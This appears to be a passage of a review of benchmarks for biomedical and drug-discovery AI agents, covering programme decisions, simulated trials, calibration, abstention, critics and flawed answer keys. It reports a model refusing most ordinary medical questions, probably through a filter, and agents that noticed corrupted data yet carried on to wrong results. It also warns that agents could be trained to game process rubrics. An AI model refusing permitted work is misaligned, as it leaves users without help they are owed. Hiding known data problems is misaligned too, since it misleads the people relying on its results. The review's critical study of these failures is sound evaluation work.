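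The average pass rate was 57% in four categories where tasks required one value, a yes-or-no decision or a single item, and 24% in four others where the agent had to select a group from many candidates. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. An agent that judged each of eight candidates independently, with 90% accuracy, would get the whole group right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Scoring each candidate separately would show how much of the gap comes from poorer judgement.

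### Advancing or holding a compound

In seven of the tasks, the agent receives results from several assays and has to decide what to advance, hold or prioritise, as a team would in a meeting about a drug programme.

Agents did well when all the results supported the same choice. In one task, they had a screening result, an image, a toxicity test and data on exposure in the body for eight unnamed compounds. Only one compound had the desired effect with an adequate safety margin and enough exposure, and agents chose it in 82% of runs.

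In another task, the right decision was to advance nothing, because no candidate was active while sparing healthy tissue. Agents got this right in 36% of runs. When they failed, they advanced a candidate because it was active, or because it harmed tumours more than healthy tissue, which doesn't make it safe. In a task about a long-term drug combination, which had a pass rate of 48%, some agents made the opposite error and dropped a strong candidate because the staining of cell colonies fell sharply. The pass rate was lowest, at 27%, on a task that required agreement across several measurements, because agents relied too heavily on one of them.

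The design of some agents may encourage this last mistake. Wijaya (2026), in *Beyond SMILES*, examined six agent frameworks for drug discovery and concluded that they optimise a single measure or a weighted sum, without weighing safety, efficacy and stability against each other. A peptide drug with ten times the activity may be less stable or have a narrower safety margin. Wijaya was the only rater and left out kinds of work that agents already do well, so the review does not show how common this weakness is in newer designs.

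LatchBio has complete results in Pi for six of the seven decisions. The table compares them with each model's score on the whole benchmark.

| Model | All 100 tasks | Six programme decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.3% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.3% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 67% |
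| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.0% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.7% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.3% | 28% |

The overall ranking and the ranking on decisions are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Opus 4.8 came first overall but last on decisions, where it passed 4 of 18 runs. Six tasks are too few to show that Opus 4.8 makes worse decisions than Grok 4.3, especially as three attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason. Even so, these results make the overall score a poor basis for choosing a model to advise on a drug programme.

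The figures for these decisions are also inconsistent. *TxBench-PP* gives a pass rate of 35% for all seven over 230 runs, but the six in the table add up to 96 passes in 198 runs. Even if every run of the seventh had failed, the overall rate would be 42%.

### Trials with a known answer

Real clinical trials make a poor answer key for a benchmark. In a typical trial, each patient gets either the drug or a comparison treatment, so nobody can see how that patient would have done on the other one. When a company abandons a drug, nobody learns whether it would have worked. A benchmark based on real trials could therefore only compare an agent's estimate with another analyst's.

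*TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) uses simulated trials, for which the true effect of each drug is known. The trials are part of a fictional drug company's data records. The benchmark has nearly 3,500 public tasks, ranging from analysing one trial to managing a multi-phase programme with limited time and money. Clifton tested 24 models.

Clifton scores an analysis by rerunning the agent's code on new trials, because one estimate can be right by luck. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, code that wrongly drops patients who left the trial early might estimate 5.1 in one trial and 3 in the next. Repeated trials also test whether the agent has stated its uncertainty correctly. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 trials, and a researcher can check this only with many trials and when the true effect is known.

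The strongest agents scored within 6% of a "process-aware" analysis, which accounts for how the data arose, even when the data violated an assumption. Their confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 95% of the time, almost exactly the intended rate. A year earlier, the best model scored 19% above the process-aware analysis (lower is better) and made serious errors on 15% of tasks. The best model now scores 3.5% above it and makes serious errors on 1%.

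These agents were worse at recognising when data needed no correction. In some tasks, the recording errors were equal across the groups being compared, but the strongest agents still corrected for them 83% of the time. If a scale added two kilograms to every patient's weight, for example, the difference in average weight between the drug group and the comparison group would still be right. Correcting the weights would add work and assumptions without improving the answer.

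### From an analysis to a programme

Running a drug programme involves deciding which evidence is worth paying for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug has a 30% chance of working, a final trial costs $100 million and a working drug brings in $500 million. Going straight to the final trial would make $50 million on average (0.3 × 500 − 100). An oracle, meaning a developer who knew in advance whether the drug worked, would run the trial only if it did, and would make $120 million on average (0.3 × (500 − 100)).

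Now suppose a smaller trial costs $20 million and always gives the right answer. A developer who ran it first would make $100 million on average (0.3 × 400 − 20), or 83% of the oracle's value. A cautious developer who always repeated the smaller trial would make $80 million, or 67%. Although both would interpret every result correctly, the cautious developer would make less because the repeat would cost another $20 million and add no information.

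Clifton scores programmes by the value that an agent's decisions achieve. The best agent reached 48% of an oracle's value, about 17% less than the 58% reached by a developer following fixed rules. Clifton reports that the other agents fell 24% to 66% short. This must also be relative to the rule-based developer, because an agent only 24% short of the oracle would have beaten the best one. On that reading, the other agents reached between about 20% and 44% of the oracle's value.

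The gap between analysis and decisions is therefore much clearer here than in MedChemBench, where some answers may be impossible to predict. The rule-based developer had no access to the truth either, but still did better than every agent. However, its rules may have suited this simulation particularly well and might do worse with different costs or diseases.

Clifton attributes the agents' difficulties to deciding when to correct data, what evidence to buy and when to stop. Measuring how much value is lost to unnecessary trials, to abandoning good drugs and to continuing bad ones would show which mistake loses the most. Another useful test would have the agent analyse each trial and fixed rules make the decision. If this did better than the agent or the rules alone, a company could use the agents' strength in statistics without relying on their judgement about when to stop.

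### What simulated and past cases leave out

A simulation lets researchers give every agent the same programme and see what would have happened had it chosen differently. They can also test unsafe or rare events repeatedly, as *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, notes. But a simulated drug can fail only in ways the simulation's designers included. The designers also set the costs and rewards, so an agent that looks too cautious when trials are expensive might look sensible when they are cheap.

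Simulating what a particular real drug will do is harder still. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) uses 7,207 registered trials to test whether simulators take account of the treatment. A simulator that ignored the treatment could still predict many outcomes reasonably well from the disease and the patients, but it would be useless for choosing between drugs. In one test on trials from 2023 onwards, the predictor could decline to answer to keep its average error to 0.10. It answered 47% of the comparisons and still missed the target, with an error of 0.111. TrialAgentBench can test an agent's statistics without predicting what real drugs will do, but its programme scores are weak evidence of how much money an agent would make or lose for a real company.

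Cases from past projects, like those in MedChemBench, are based on real biology but record only what the researchers did. If a model proposes a compound that nobody made, there is no result to compare it with. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the related problem that a sound design may lose marks for differing from the published one.

Hindsight can also affect how a past case is written, because the writer knows the outcome when choosing which earlier results to include. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) looked for this effect in tests of medical diagnosis. Telling a simulator the correct diagnosis made its test results at most 1.35 percentage points better at indicating that diagnosis, but the researchers detected traces of hindsight in the context of the cases. Drug-discovery problems could contain similar clues. One way to check would be to hide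 the structures and ask chemists to guess the chosen compound from the wording and the selection of results.

Past cases are also an unrepresentative sample, since projects that fail early often leave little public record. *TrialDesignBench* (2026), which tests the design of first-stage human trials, draws largely on completed, well-documented cancer trials. No model matched its reference designs, but those designs follow one expert workflow, so some mismatches may be acceptable alternatives. The *SMDD-Bench Leaderboard* covers computer-generated drug-design tasks that are guaranteed to have a solution, whereas a real team may need to recognise that its target will not lead to a drug.

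A test on a live project would avoid several of these problems, because neither the agent nor the people writing the question would know the result in advance. Before each round of experiments, the agent could record which compound it would make, and the laboratory could then make both the agent's choice and the chemists' choice. This would be practical for choosing compounds, where results may arrive within weeks, but a whole drug programme takes years, and the agent would be out of date by the end.

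## Whether agents can judge their own work

An agent that is often wrong can still be useful if its user knows which answers to check. Suppose an agent is about to name smoothened as the top drug target for basal cell carcinoma. It could state how likely that answer is to be right, or decline to answer because the evidence is too weak. It could reread its draft and find that it never applied the tumour-suppressor rule. It could also have noticed, before drafting anything, that the variant file it downloaded was half empty.

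An agent may judge its own work well in one respect and badly in another. In FlowBench, some models that declined unanswerable questions still proposed unsafe repairs to broken pipelines.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score measures the gap between confidence and results. For *N* answers, let *pᵢ* be the stated probability that answer *i* is right, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

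Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose three agents answer the same ten questions and each gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 | 0.33 |
| 60% on every answer | (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six right answers, 20% on the four wrong ones | (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.04) / 10 | 0.02 |

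The agent that always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which four answers to check. The agent in the last row is slightly less well calibrated but much more useful.

An agent's confidence should also determine when it declines to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, for example, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess.

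Some benchmarks reward guessing in this way. According to *ToolUniverse*, the scoring procedure of Biomni, a general biomedical agent, counts an abstention as incorrect. In contrast, *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of questions about drug labels, includes some questions that the label doesn't answer. A model gets those right only by declining to answer, but it loses the mark if it declines an answerable question.

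### Quality and safety in CARDBiomedBench

Bianchi, Willey and colleagues (2025) scored accuracy and abstention separately in *CARDBiomedBench*. Their open-ended questions cover the genetics of brain diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and the drugs for them. BiomedSQL later reused the questions for database queries. The researchers prompted each model to abstain when unsure. An LLM judge then compared the models' answers to about 10,000 questions with experts' answers. It gave 3 points for a fully accurate answer and 2 for one with minor inaccuracies, and both scores count as correct.

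If a model gives *C* correct answers and *W* wrong ones and abstains *A* times, the two measures are:

- Response quality rate = *C* / (*C* + *A* + *W*)
- Safety rate = *A* / (*A* + *W*)

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and a Perplexity model based on the largest Llama 3.1. The table gives the two rates for four of them. The other columns can be calculated from those rates.

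| Model | Quality | Safety | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 41% | 38% | 22% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 31% | 20% | 43% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 76% | 57% | 18% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 73% | 59% | 22% | 46% |

Claude and Gemini look almost equally safe, but Claude was right more often when it answered. Gemini answered only about half as many questions as GPT-4o and was no more accurate when it answered, so it either abstained on the wrong questions or knew less.

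The safety rate can't distinguish these cases. It rises even when a model abstains on a question it would have answered correctly, and a model that abstained on every question would score 100%.

Koretsky and colleagues' 2026 results on these questions show the same trade-off, and the highest quality score was 51%. The most cautious model scored 75% on safety and 24% on quality, so close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores that it may be the same model.

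Most of the failures that Bianchi and colleagues examined came from models that couldn't reach the data or do the calculation. GPT-4o, for example, invented a p-value. A model without a database should abstain on many of these questions, but an agent with one should look up the number.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with doubt

Newer models may decline to answer for other reasons. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of medical and biological questions, without tools or extended reasoning. It refused 17.4% of the medical licensing questions in MedQA and 20.0% of the questions in PubMedQA. On RareBench, where the model must suggest rare diseases that fit a list of symptoms, it refused 99.4%. It apparently refused none of the questions in two sets of medical scans. GPT-5 and two older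 Claude models refused almost nothing on the text benchmarks.

Difficulty doesn't explain these refusals. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 failed to answer correctly, it refused 222, and the three other models all got 215 of the 258 right. Basic-science questions made up 92.3% of its refusals but 45.1% of the questions it answered. On RareBench, the refusals came back as empty responses, which suggests that a filter acts before the model writes anything. With a more neutral prompt, Fable 5 again refused 1,011 of 1,115 cases.

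CARDBiomedBench's formula would give Fable 5 a safety rate of 86% on MedQA (222/258), although its refusals depended on the question's subject. It answered 96.6% of the other questions correctly. A test of abstention in current models has to count blocked answers separately from admissions of uncertainty, because otherwise a stricter filter could be mistaken for better judgement.

### How BioVerge pairs a proposer with a critic

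A critic is a model, or a second role for the same model, that reviews a draft and asks for changes. *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a critic on biomedical hypotheses. The agent receives two entities, such as a chemical and a disease, and must propose how they are related. It can search 10.6 million relations from papers published before 2024. The answer key has 177 relations involving diabetes that first appeared in 2024, in highly ranked journals.

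The agent has a generation module and an evaluation module, both running on GPT-4o mini. For one query, on heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes), they worked as follows:

1. The generation module searched for known relations between the two and found none. It proposed that heavy metals cause the disease through oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells.
2. The evaluation module checked that this relation wasn't in the database, then looked for papers on both entities and again found none.
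3. It broadened the search to heavy metals and oxidative stress and read five abstracts, on subjects such as cancer, kidney damage and algae.
4. It marked the proposal as new, gave it 75 out of 100 for reasonableness and wrote feedback.

If a proposal's score reaches a preset threshold, the agent submits it. Otherwise, the generation module receives the feedback and tries again. If none does within the maximum number of rounds, a model picks the best proposal from the record. The modules share a memory in one version, but in the second version neither has access to the other's earlier work.

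A proposed relation counts as novel if it is not in the pre-2024 database, and as aligned if it matches the relation in the 2024 paper. An LLM judge also scores the novelty and alignment of the written explanation out of 100.

| Setting | Novel relations | Aligned relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no data | 94.4% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, given relevant articles | 93.2% | 43.4% |
| Generation module only | 100% | 33.9% |
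| Both modules, shared memory, threshold 30 | 99.4% | 32.8% |
| Same, threshold 50 | 100% | 38.4% |
| Same, threshold 70 | 100% | 33.9% |
| Same, threshold 90 | 100% | 31.1% |
| Both modules, separate memories, all thresholds | 98.3% to 100% | 17.5% to 26.0% |

Yang and colleagues' results give little support for their conclusion that self-evaluation significantly improves novelty and relevance. Novelty was already 100% with the generation module alone, because that module could also search the database. Alignment rose from 33.9% to 38.4%, a difference of eight of the 177 queries, and this gain appeared at only one of four thresholds. Scores for written explanations rose by about half a point or less. Simply giving the model relevant articles produced more aligned relations than any version of the agent did.

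The shared-memory critic also usually accepted the agent's first proposal, even when the threshold was 90, since the agent averaged only 1.05 to 1.26 rounds. Only 31.1% of the proposals at that threshold matched the later paper. If each score of 90 meant a 90% chance of a match, the Brier score would be about 0.56, compared with 0.21 for an agent that always stated 31%. This reading is harsh because the module rates reasonableness, and a reasonable idea may be true without appearing in a 2024 paper. Still, a critic that approves nearly everything doesn't help a user choose which ideas to pursue.

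With separate memories, the critic was stricter but the results were worse, and alignment fell further as the threshold rose. Yang and colleagues attribute this to vague feedback, such as a comment that the evidence was insufficient. Rejecting more drafts can also make results worse if the critic is poor at recognising wrong answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 answers right and succeeds on 40% of second attempts. A critic that sends back 28 wrong answers and 12 right ones raises the total to 64, while one that sends back 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones lowers it to 50.

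### Biomni with and without a critic

*Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents* tested whether a critic helps Biomni on the 50 questions of BixBench-Verified-50. It also tested the tool retriever, a model that selects relevant tools and databases before the agent plans. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in six combinations of critic and retriever. The best result, 60%, came from GPT-4.1 with the retriever and a critic that reviewed the work at the end of the run.

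GPT-4.1's highest score, 60%, represents 30 right answers out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Because it is the highest of six scores, it is likely to be inflated by chance. If GPT-4.1 had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in all six settings, and the results varied independently, the highest score would be about 59% on average.

Because both settings use the same questions, comparing them question by question is more sensitive. But suppose a critic corrected eight answers and spoiled two, a gain of 12 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. With fifty questions, a test could detect a critic that corrects ten answers and spoils none, but not one that corrects only two or three. Newer agents score near 90% on the same questions, so a stronger model and harness probably matter much more than a critic.

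*HeurekaBench* (2026) provides some separate evidence that the retriever helps. It ran Biomni three times with each of two open-weight models on 12 questions about single-cell data that required specialist tools, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the retriever, the average score rose from 1.56 to 2.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 1.80 to 1.92 for Qwen3-235B, which is within the variation between runs.

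### Corrupted files and decoys

A critic that reviews an agent's reasoning may never look at the files the reasoning is based on. *BioAgent Bench* tests whether an agent notices bad data by damaging the input files for ten standard analyses, such as finding the mutation behind a case of cystic fibrosis. The agent noticed the damage in seven of the ten. In the cystic fibrosis task, the researchers had scrambled the information about the family members so that it contradicted the question, but the agent continued and reported a wrong result.

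In at least four of the seven tasks, the agent noticed the damage but carried on, usually by trying another analysis or downloading other reference data. Replacing a damaged copy of a public genome may be sensible if the agent reports it, but nothing can replace a patient's own sample. The desired behaviour, identifying the damage and stopping, was clearest in a task on muscle cells before and after exercise.

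Some of the damaged files were unreadable, so the software would have failed whether or not the agent noticed the damage. The more dangerous files opened normally but contained implausible values. BioAgent Bench mainly measures the share of steps completed, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% with clean files. An agent that ignored the damage and finished would score higher than one that rightly stopped.

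In a second test, the researchers added a decoy file that the agent should have ignored. The agent used the decoy in two of the ten tasks. In one, it loaded every file whose name had a certain ending and so included the genome of an unrelated organism. In the other, it searched for bacteria using a database of viruses.

These counts are rough because each task had only one run per condition. Detecting seven of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of about 40% to 89%. Single runs can also be noisy. In a third test, which added around 800 to 1,900 words of needless background to the prompt, completion fell by 28 percentage points on average but rose by 75 points on one task.

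### When a small error becomes the next input

A mistake early in a run does more damage if later steps rely on it. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) describes a chemistry agent running a routine check on whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts. The agent made a small error and based further work on it.

Suppose an agent wrongly records that a compound has no known liver effects. It then leaves out a liver test, ranks the compound above a safer one and writes a report based on these decisions. A critic that reads only the report will find it consistent, because the false record supports each later decision. To find the error, somebody has to check the record against its source.

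*AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis* (Yesil, 2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that drafted excellent research plans but made silent, repetitive coding errors that required human oversight to catch. Errors that an agent tends to repeat are particularly hard to find by asking the same agent to try again.

### Checks from outside the agent

Self-review seems to work best when the agent has something specific to check its draft against. FlowBench's agent produced complete plans when a dependency graph listed the steps and an extra pass looked for anything missing. A general instruction to reconsider has helped less. Up to three rounds of review didn't improve BMSQL's database queries, and in TxBench-PP some agents found the right answer and then abandoned it.

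Rerunning an analysis can expose the agent's arbitrary choices. *BioAgent Bench* had GPT-5.2 run its tasks four times and measured the overlap between the results, from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical lists. The overlap was 1 for the cystic fibrosis mutation but only 0.004 for a comparison of bacterial gene clusters, where a user who saw the four nearly unrelated lists would know not to trust any of them. The paper gives an average overlap of 0.43, but the nine tasks with a result average 0.48.

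Agreement among agents is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since the three agents that failed the melanoma task made the same mistake despite using different models. Rerunning the same code on the same data is weaker still, because it will normally reproduce any error. A better check would be to run the code on simulated data with a known result, as Clifton did with clinical trials.

A second model can catch errors that the first tends to miss, as long as it doesn't tend to miss them too. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* describes a study in which one model made a medical recommendation and others reviewed it. Safety scores were up to six times those of single models, and mixing different types of model worked best. Sixfold was the largest gain, and the study concerned medical advice, but the advantage of mixing is plausible because a reviewer that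 interprets an unclear rule the same way as the agent, as Bioptic's validator and judge might, will approve the same mistakes. Solvers also stop being independent checks if they see one another's answers.

A database lookup is the strongest of these checks when the question has a recorded answer. BioVerge's agent used lookups to avoid proposing known relations, and a program could use one to confirm that an identifier exists or belongs to the right species. But the melanoma agents consulted a suitable database and still took the wrong number from it. For the liver question, a lookup could confirm a side effect listed on an approved drug's label, but finding nothing for an experimental compound might only mean that nobody has tested it.

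Agents can misjudge their tools as well as their answers, and the remedy for misjudging tools is to run them. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) gave a standard agent every tool it needed for a set of tasks. In 15 of its 18 failures, the agent stopped early because it concluded that no available tool could finish the job. The paper's method, which tries tools in separate branches before committing to one, found workable sequences that the standard agent had given up on.

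An agent needn't run all of these checks at every step, because some take more time and computing than others. A program can look up an identifier or test a file for impossible values after each step, before anything else depends on the result. Rerunning the whole task or using a second model makes more sense before an expensive decision, such as which compound to synthesise.

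## How answers are graded and where answer keys fail

A benchmark can produce a wrong grade because the grading method rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one, or because the answer key is wrong. Auditors of two widely used benchmarks found faults in about three in ten of the biology questions they examined, and models scored higher on the corrected versions.

### Four ways to grade an answer

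The wrong grades in this table are hypothetical, but each could happen under the usual rules.

| Method | What it handles well | A wrong grade it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Identifiers, gene symbols and whole numbers | Rejects "smoothened" because the key has "SMO" |
| A program that tests the answer | Questions with many valid answers, such as DNA primers | Accepts primers that copy the right stretch of DNA but also copy another one that the program never checked |
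| An expert rubric | Long answers with several parts | Gives 93% to an answer with the wrong conclusion, as LifeSciBench's PILRA rubric would allow |
| An LLM judge | Correct answers in unexpected wording | Accepts a share of 1/3 when the key is a ratio of 1:3, which means a share of 1/4 |

Graders can reject correct answers over trivial differences in format. Stanford University (2025) gives the real example of a benchmark whose key had "$5" and whose grader rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00". *BenchGuard* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for auditing benchmarks with language models, notes that a grading program may also reject correct output just because it is in a different order.

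Many benchmarks combine these methods. BixBench's verified subset uses an LLM judge for 20 of its 50 questions, exact matching for 17 and an accepted numerical range for 13, according to the *BixBench-Verified-50* dataset page.

Multiple choice avoids arguments about wording, but it changes what the test measures. bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark* reports that the company's agent scored 71.3% on the verified subset with open answers and 90.0% with answer options. If each question had four options, guessing on the questions the agent would otherwise miss would explain only about 7 points of that 18.7-point gain. The options may also have shown the agent which kind of analysis the question's author intended, or the open grading may have rejected some correct answers.

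### A judge that can only overturn rejections

BioMedArena grades answers with a fixed form in two stages. A rule first passes any answer that matches the key. An LLM judge then decides the rest, including responses in which the program can't find an answer. Wu and colleagues added the judge to accept answers such as "1/3" where the key has "1:3". That is sensible if both stand for the same ratio, but wrong if one is a share of the total.

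Let *R* be the share of all answers that the rule accepts, and *J* the share that the rule rejects and the judge then accepts:

Final score = *R* + *J*

Since *J* can't be negative, the judge can't lower the score. Suppose the rule accepts 60 of 100 answers, but two of those are wrong and matched the key by luck. Of the 40 answers it rejects, 10 are right. The judge accepts nine of those 10 and also three wrong answers. The final score is 72, although only 68 answers are right. Here the judge still makes the score more accurate, because the rule alone would have given 60. But it can't remove the two lucky matches, because it reviews only rejected answers. Having the judge also review a sample of accepted answers would show how common such matches are.

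A lenient judge also helps weak models more than strong ones. If it accepted a tenth of wrong answers, a model with 70 wrong answers out of 100 would gain 7 points, while a model with 10 wrong answers would gain 1. Wu and colleagues use the same judge for every model, which keeps the standard constant but doesn't stop a lenient judge from narrowing the gap between weak and strong models.

### Checking small claims instead of whole answers

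DrugDiscoveryBench leaves its judge much less room for interpretation. Scale Labs published 920 rubric criteria for the 82 tasks, and most tasks have a short answer. GPT-5.4 reads the agent's final answer once and checks it against the weighted outcome criteria. The answer must meet all of them to pass. The judge accepts rounding differences in the last digit of a calculated decimal, but identifiers, whole-number counts and categories must match exactly.

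Scale Labs also tried Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges and reports near-perfect agreement with GPT-5.4. The three judges come from different companies, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be favouring OpenAI's models. However, all three use the same answer key, so if it is wrong, they will agree on the wrong grade.

When an answer needs full credit to pass, a single wrong rejection by the judge fails a correct answer, but a wrong answer passes only if the judge wrongly accepts every criterion the answer misses. If a task has five outcome criteria and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer would fail about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), assuming the mistakes are independent. Terse criteria are therefore especially important under this rule.

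### Whether to grade the process

Some of DrugDiscoveryBench's 920 criteria grade the agent's process. Scale Labs releases the results for these criteria but leaves them out of the main score, so an agent that correctly guesses SMO by luck can still earn full marks.

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (*PLOS Medicine*, 2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues argue for grading an agent's whole sequence of decisions. When a patient arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain, for example, the patient's history should guide the blood tests, and the blood tests should guide the scans. An agent that ordered every possible test might reach the right diagnosis, but it would expose the patient to unnecessary procedures and waste money. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks to assess whether each action made sense at the time, whether the agent skipped a safety check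 and whether it used more resources than it needed.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also caution that doctors often have several safe ways to reach a diagnosis, so a benchmark that demanded one fixed sequence of steps would penalise good care. They suggest that expert panels define a range of acceptable practice, though this would be expensive and need regular updates. They also warn that developers could train agents to perform the steps that earn marks without making them more useful to doctors.

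A small trial in biology shows how hard it is to write a fair process rubric. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) introduces BiomniBench, which grades how an agent reasons, handles data, chooses methods, applies statistics and uses sources. On its first 15 tasks, senior scientists from large drug companies scored 68.5, Phylo's own agent scored 65.0 and junior scientists scored 48.5. The senior scientists may have lost almost a third of the marks because they made real mistakes, or because the rubric requires steps that they reasonably skip or don't write down. Having other experts review the steps that lost marks would help show which.

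Process grades are probably most useful as a separate score. Graders can then spot a lucky guess or an unsafe shortcut without marking down an agent that found a better method than the rubric's author did.

### How answer keys go wrong

Some keys depend on disputed biology, as with the conflicting studies of a genetic variant and metformin. More often, the question leaves out a choice that its author made. Tu and colleagues give two examples from BixBench:

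- One question asks how strongly gene length is correlated with average gene activity. The author's code first discards genes with fewer than ten counts in total, but the question doesn't mention this filter.
- Another asks the agent to compare gene activity in people with and without a disease. The author's code also adjusts for sex, which the question doesn't request.

An agent could follow either question exactly and still get an answer that doesn't match the key. Tu and colleagues suggest that authors become so used to their own method that they no longer notice its hidden choices. Phylo found similar gaps. For example, one question about "benign" variants didn't say whether to include those labelled "likely benign".

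Other keys contain plain errors. In some BixBench questions, according to Phylo, the author had run DESeq2, a program that compares gene activity, on already normalised data. DESeq2 expects raw counts, so an agent that used it properly would disagree with the key.

A correct key can also go out of date. The answer to the SMO task depends on how many isoforms UniProt lists for each protein. If UniProt's curators added several to another candidate's record, an agent that followed every rule could name that protein and be marked wrong. Scale Labs acknowledges this kind of drift in its date-stamped tasks. Benchmark makers can supply a stored copy of the database, but this no longer tests whether an agent can use the live one. They can also rerun the reference solution before each round of tests, which keeps the task realistic but makes old and new scores harder to compare.

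### The audit of BixBench

Phylo's agents scored poorly on BixBench even though users found them helpful, so Phylo examined the benchmark. It sampled questions, removed some faulty ones and revised others with help from domain experts. The resulting verified subset has 50 questions, 17 of which have new wording, a corrected answer or both. Phylo then ran the same four agents on the subset.

| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified subset | Difference |
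|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 points |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 points |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 points |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 points |

Phylo attributes a meaningful part of the original failures to the benchmark, and the hidden filters and misused software support this. But the revisions can't account for all of the rise. They changed 17 of the 50 questions, which could raise an agent's score by at most 34 points, and Biomni Lab and Edison Analysis gained more than that. The 50 questions must have been somewhat easier for these two agents than the full set, perhaps because Phylo had removed the worst ones.

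Some revisions may have made questions easier as well as clearer. According to the dataset page, some of the changes named the expected tools or methods, and in FlowBench, models planned far better when the prompt named the tools. Phylo sells Biomni Lab, which came first on both versions, so it had an interest in the result. Running the agents on the old and new wording of the same 50 questions would measure the effect of the revisions alone.

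### Finding faults with language models

Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at Phylo, used the 17 revised questions to test whether language models could do such an audit. They split the experts' revisions into 24 issues. Five models then checked each question, its reference code and its grading rules for contradictions. The best model identified 13 of the 24 issues exactly, and the five between them identified 20. The audit cost less than $15 in total.

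The models also produced 383 findings for the 50 questions, including duplicates. On the revised questions, only 23% to 47% of a model's findings exactly matched an expert's, depending on the model. Some of the rest may be real faults that the experts missed. For example, the reference code for one question drops two samples without explanation, which all five models flagged but the experts' notes don't mention. Any such faults left in the verified subset would matter a good deal, because the leading agents now miss only about five of its questions.

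Stanford AI Lab narrows the search for flawed questions by looking at how models answer. For example, a question that strong models miss and weak models get right is worth rechecking. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions its method put first for review were flawed.

### The corrected biology and chemistry in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on many subjects. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse then released a smaller, checked "Gold" set, which supplied the 149 questions in BioMedArena's HLE-Gold test. The exam's makers later did their own check and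 estimated the error rate at about 18%, so the auditors disagree about which answers are wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) kept a question only if leading models failed it, which probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers correctly will be marked wrong on any question whose key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail all of those and a fifth of the 950 sound ones. The exam would keep 240 questions, and 21% of them would have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions. The Decoder also reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

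A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because judging them required rarer expertise or experts disagreed about them. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

On the full exam, seven models gained between 8 and 12 points. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions with a revised problem or answer. Among the revised questions, biology and medicine had some of the largest gains, while chemistry had smaller ones. In biology and medicine, 97% of the answer faults that Zhai and colleagues found were wrong answers rather than vague or incomplete ones.

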